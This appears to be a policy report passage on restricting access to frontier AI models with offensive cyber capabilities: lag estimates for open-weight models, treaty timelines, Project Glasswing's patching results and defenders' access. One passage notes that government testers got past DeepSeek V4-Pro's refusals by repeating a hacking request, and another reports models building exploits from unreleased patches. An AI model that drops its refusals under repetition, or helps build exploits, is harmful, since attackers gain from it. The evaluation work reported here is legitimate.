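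It is unclear whether any body could list the United States or China. FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for company transparency in 2016 but did not grey-list it. This was not simply favouritism, since the country had scored well enough in other areas to avoid listing under the rules. Russia is a better test. FATF suspended its membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put it on either list, despite Ukraine's requests. FATF has grey-listed middling powers among its members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never a member as powerful as the United States or China.

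An AI organization would find this harder still. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That would help persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also let them help judge their own compliance. If the organization decertified the United States anyway, its other members would have to give up American models and chips. The allies' alarm when they lost access to two models in June 2026 suggests they would rather change the rules. Certification could put pressure on countries like Malaysia, which chips pass through on their way to China, but much less on the two countries where most frontier models are made.

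## How long can access be restricted, and who bears the cost?

Even a perfectly enforced restriction on one model loses its effect once another model can do the same things. In 2026, several groups of testers estimated that the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That gap gives defenders some time to repair software, but governments usually need longer to agree on a rule. Restricting access also shuts out people who want to use the models for defence, many of them in poorer countries.

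### How a capability spreads

Rival developers can reach the same capability independently. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has measured (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). An export control on Mythos would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5, because OpenAI did not need Anthropic's weights to build it.

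Open-weight release spreads a capability furthest, and refusals trained into the model offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI repeated the request until the model complied.

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a rival model's abilities by training on its answers, but the copy may be uneven. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored higher than any previous open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but still far below the leading American models. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain the gap. This is plausible, because a developer can copy only the answers it gets, and American models refuse many questions about hacking. But the test scores do not establish how Moonshot trained its model.

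Theft would remove the delay altogether, since a thief with the weights has the original model.

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability is also falling. In data published by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 150 on an index of general capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 computation figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, Kimi K2.5 reached a similar score with about an eleventh of the computation. Kimi K2.5 also falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

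A developer can also improve an old model instead of training a new one. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical commentary by the Italian firm noze, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai attributed all the gains in its GLM-5.3 model to further training on the same base as GLM-5.2. Officials who assessed only the base model would have missed those gains.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because it counts the open model as having caught up whenever that is plausible. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the gap grows to six months.

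The index combines many public benchmarks, so it measures general ability, not the ability to cause harm. Epoch AI notes two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models.

AISI tested models' cyber skills directly, starting with 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

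AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. That range understates how far behind V4-Pro is, since it did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and AISI regards the results from these networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. On the other hand, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models.

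Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put the lag on cyber tasks at about 5.7 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months for GLM-5.3. These groups used different tests, so their figures do not establish whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

Tom Uren was premature when he argued in a June newsletter that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot (Uren (2026)). The US government's testing body, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and none of these tests shows an open model matching Mythos Preview. AISI also warns that open developers may not match the jump of April 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

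A weaker model can still be dangerous if it is cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Claude models it compared and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, but repetition won't help with a step the model cannot do at all.

### Can a rule arrive in time?

Security Council Resolution 1540 took seven months from President Bush's proposal to adoption. If governments started negotiating a resolution the day a closed model with a new dangerous capability appeared, and worked just as fast, the Council would adopt it about seven months later.

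| Event | Months after the model appears |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model catches up, on Epoch AI's main estimate | 4 |
| The Council adopts the resolution | 7 |
| First national reports fall due | 13 |
| A state as quick as the United Arab Emirates passes an export control law | 47 |
| A state as slow as Malaysia passes one | 79 |

The last two rows give the time from Bush's proposal to the laws of 2007 and 2010, which owed much to American pressure. Even on AISI's longest estimate, the open model would arrive at about the same time as the resolution. A seven-month delay mattered much less in 2004, because building a centrifuge plant took years as well as the right parts.

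The time a restriction gains is roughly:

time gained = lag − delay before enforcement

With a four-month lag and a seven-month negotiation, agreement would come three months too late, not counting the time governments need to pass laws. If governments had already agreed on the rule and needed only a month to test a new model and apply the rule to it, they would gain three months, and could gain a similar period with each new generation. Outsiders would still get every capability eventually, but defenders would see each one first.

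A rule agreed beforehand would have to refer to a test result, since nobody could name the model in advance. Governments would need to keep revising the tests, and a group that meets once a year and decides by consensus would struggle to keep up. National authorities can act much faster, as the US Commerce Department did in June. A group could therefore agree on the tests, and each government could issue its own orders when a model fails them.

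The lag depends on decisions by a few companies. The leading open-weight models in these tests all come from Chinese developers, so China could lengthen the lag by making them delay publication. If the United States adopted a rule without China, those developers would still determine the lag.

### What did defenders do with the time?

Anthropic tried to use such a lead with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview. Its partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to secure critical software before attackers had a comparable model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

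Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the best evidence that the approach can work. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, while work with an earlier Claude model led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Nobody knows how many of these an attacker would have found, but Mozilla has engineers who know the code and can send updates to its users.

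Many open-source projects have no such staff. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and by late May had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down so they could write the fixes.

By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company critical of Anthropic, calls this "a staggering failure". Over the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

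But the ledger understates the number of repairs. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total, so it evidently omits many of the partners' fixes to their own code. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Some of the unfixed findings may also not need repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

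VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But one would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Across 18 Firefox patches, Anthropic found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users. Many companies take weeks or months to repair their software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such unreleased fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An open model that trails the frontier can therefore still help attackers exploit flaws that a better model found.

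The extra months seem to have helped organisations that could already write and distribute fixes quickly. Volunteer maintainers need extra people more than extra time. Anthropic has teamed up with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, to help these maintainers sort through the reports.

### Defenders who go without

The less restricted Chinese model that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents in July was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council, The Indian Express reported.

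Delangue was complaining about limits on what users could do with American models, not about an export ban. A provider can relax these limits for people it trusts, as Anthropic does through a programme for approved security professionals. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so it needs to have enrolled beforehand. A small hospital or town council is less likely than Hugging Face to have done so, or to have engineers who can run an open model instead.

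Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos thinks developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. His point about speed is sound, but withholding future models would not remove GLM-5.2 from attackers' computers, and defenders still need something to use against it.

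Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive American or Chinese model. Hugging Face also looked for a less restrictive model, but for a legitimate purpose. If both countries adopted the common limits Chan recommends, attackers would have fewer models to turn to, but so would defenders whose requests looked suspicious. The two countries would therefore also need a shared way of approving defenders.

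Poorer countries have more to lose from restricted access. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations, but these were in only slightly more than 15 countries. Other countries benefit when Apple or Mozilla fixes a product used worldwide, provided they install the update, but they get no such help with locally written software, such as a government's tax system. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, notes that many developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and have less capacity to respond. That makes access to defensive tools more valuable to them, though it also makes them easier targets if dangerous models spread.

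### Are supplier groups cartels?

States outside the supplier groups have long complained that a few rich countries decide who may buy advanced technology. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has objected to "undue restrictions" on peaceful nuclear exports at meetings on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Excluded states did not write the control lists and usually cannot find out why a supplier refused a sale. If the restriction also keeps them from building a competing industry, they see the supplier group as little different from a cartel.

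Suppliers answer that their restraint protects everyone, including states that export nothing sensitive, because a nerve-gas attack or a pandemic could kill people in any country. Members also give up sales, whereas a cartel limits supply to increase its members' profits. Controls usually require a licence, which a legitimate buyer can often get.

India's experience gives both sides some support. India criticised the groups as discriminatory for decades, then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. Its admission showed that the groups would accept a former critic, though few other countries have India's size or its value to Washington as a partner. It also suggests that India objected partly to being left out.

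The complaint is stronger for AI than it was for centrifuges, because almost every industry could use a frontier model, while very few buyers need a centrifuge plant. American officials also say openly that they want to keep a technological lead over China, so an excluded state has reason to doubt that a restriction is only about safety. Qi argues in his reply to Chan that cooperation should build other countries' capacity and not become "technological exclusion". He would aim restrictions at clearly defined high-risk uses. That is easier with a hosted model, because the provider can refuse individual requests, than with weights, which a supplier must either hand over or withhold.

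### China's cooperation organisation

China is offering countries outside the American-led groups an alternative. On 17 June 2026, as the G7 summit discussed "trusted partner" access to American models, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all countries to join a new AI organisation. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the G7 talks with China's offer of cheap or free models.

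A month later, 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, and the total later reached 38. None of the signatories named in press reports belongs to the G7.

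The organisation is not yet fully operating. In November, China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia has since accepted it. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and Russia's acceptance, so it is unclear whether the agreement is in force for the other signatories.

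The World AI Cooperation Organization is not itself a non-treaty instrument, because states are joining through a formal agreement, which Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls a treaty. It could still sponsor voluntary standards. Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, reports that its stated aims include making AI safe and fair, but its announced work is mostly sharing technology and training people. None of these reports mentions limits on who may obtain a dangerous model.

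### Could safe access win support for controls?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a model for combining access with restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitating the exchange of equipment and knowledge. Nearly every state has joined, but it is hard to tell how much this offer influenced them, because many also wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb.

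Sharing nuclear technology also had risks. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats.

Remote access to a model would be safer for the supplier, which could watch for misuse and close an account, whereas Canada could not take back the plutonium. But that control makes the offer less attractive to the recipient. After the American order of June 2026, a government considering such an offer would want the supplier to promise to cut off access only for specified reasons, with notice and a chance to appeal.

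Free open-weight models are a bigger obstacle. Nuclear suppliers could attach conditions to a reactor because few others could build one. A country that can download a comparable model four to seven months later has little reason to accept inspections or strict controls just to get one sooner. AI suppliers would have to offer things it cannot download, such as computing power, trained security staff and help repairing its own software.
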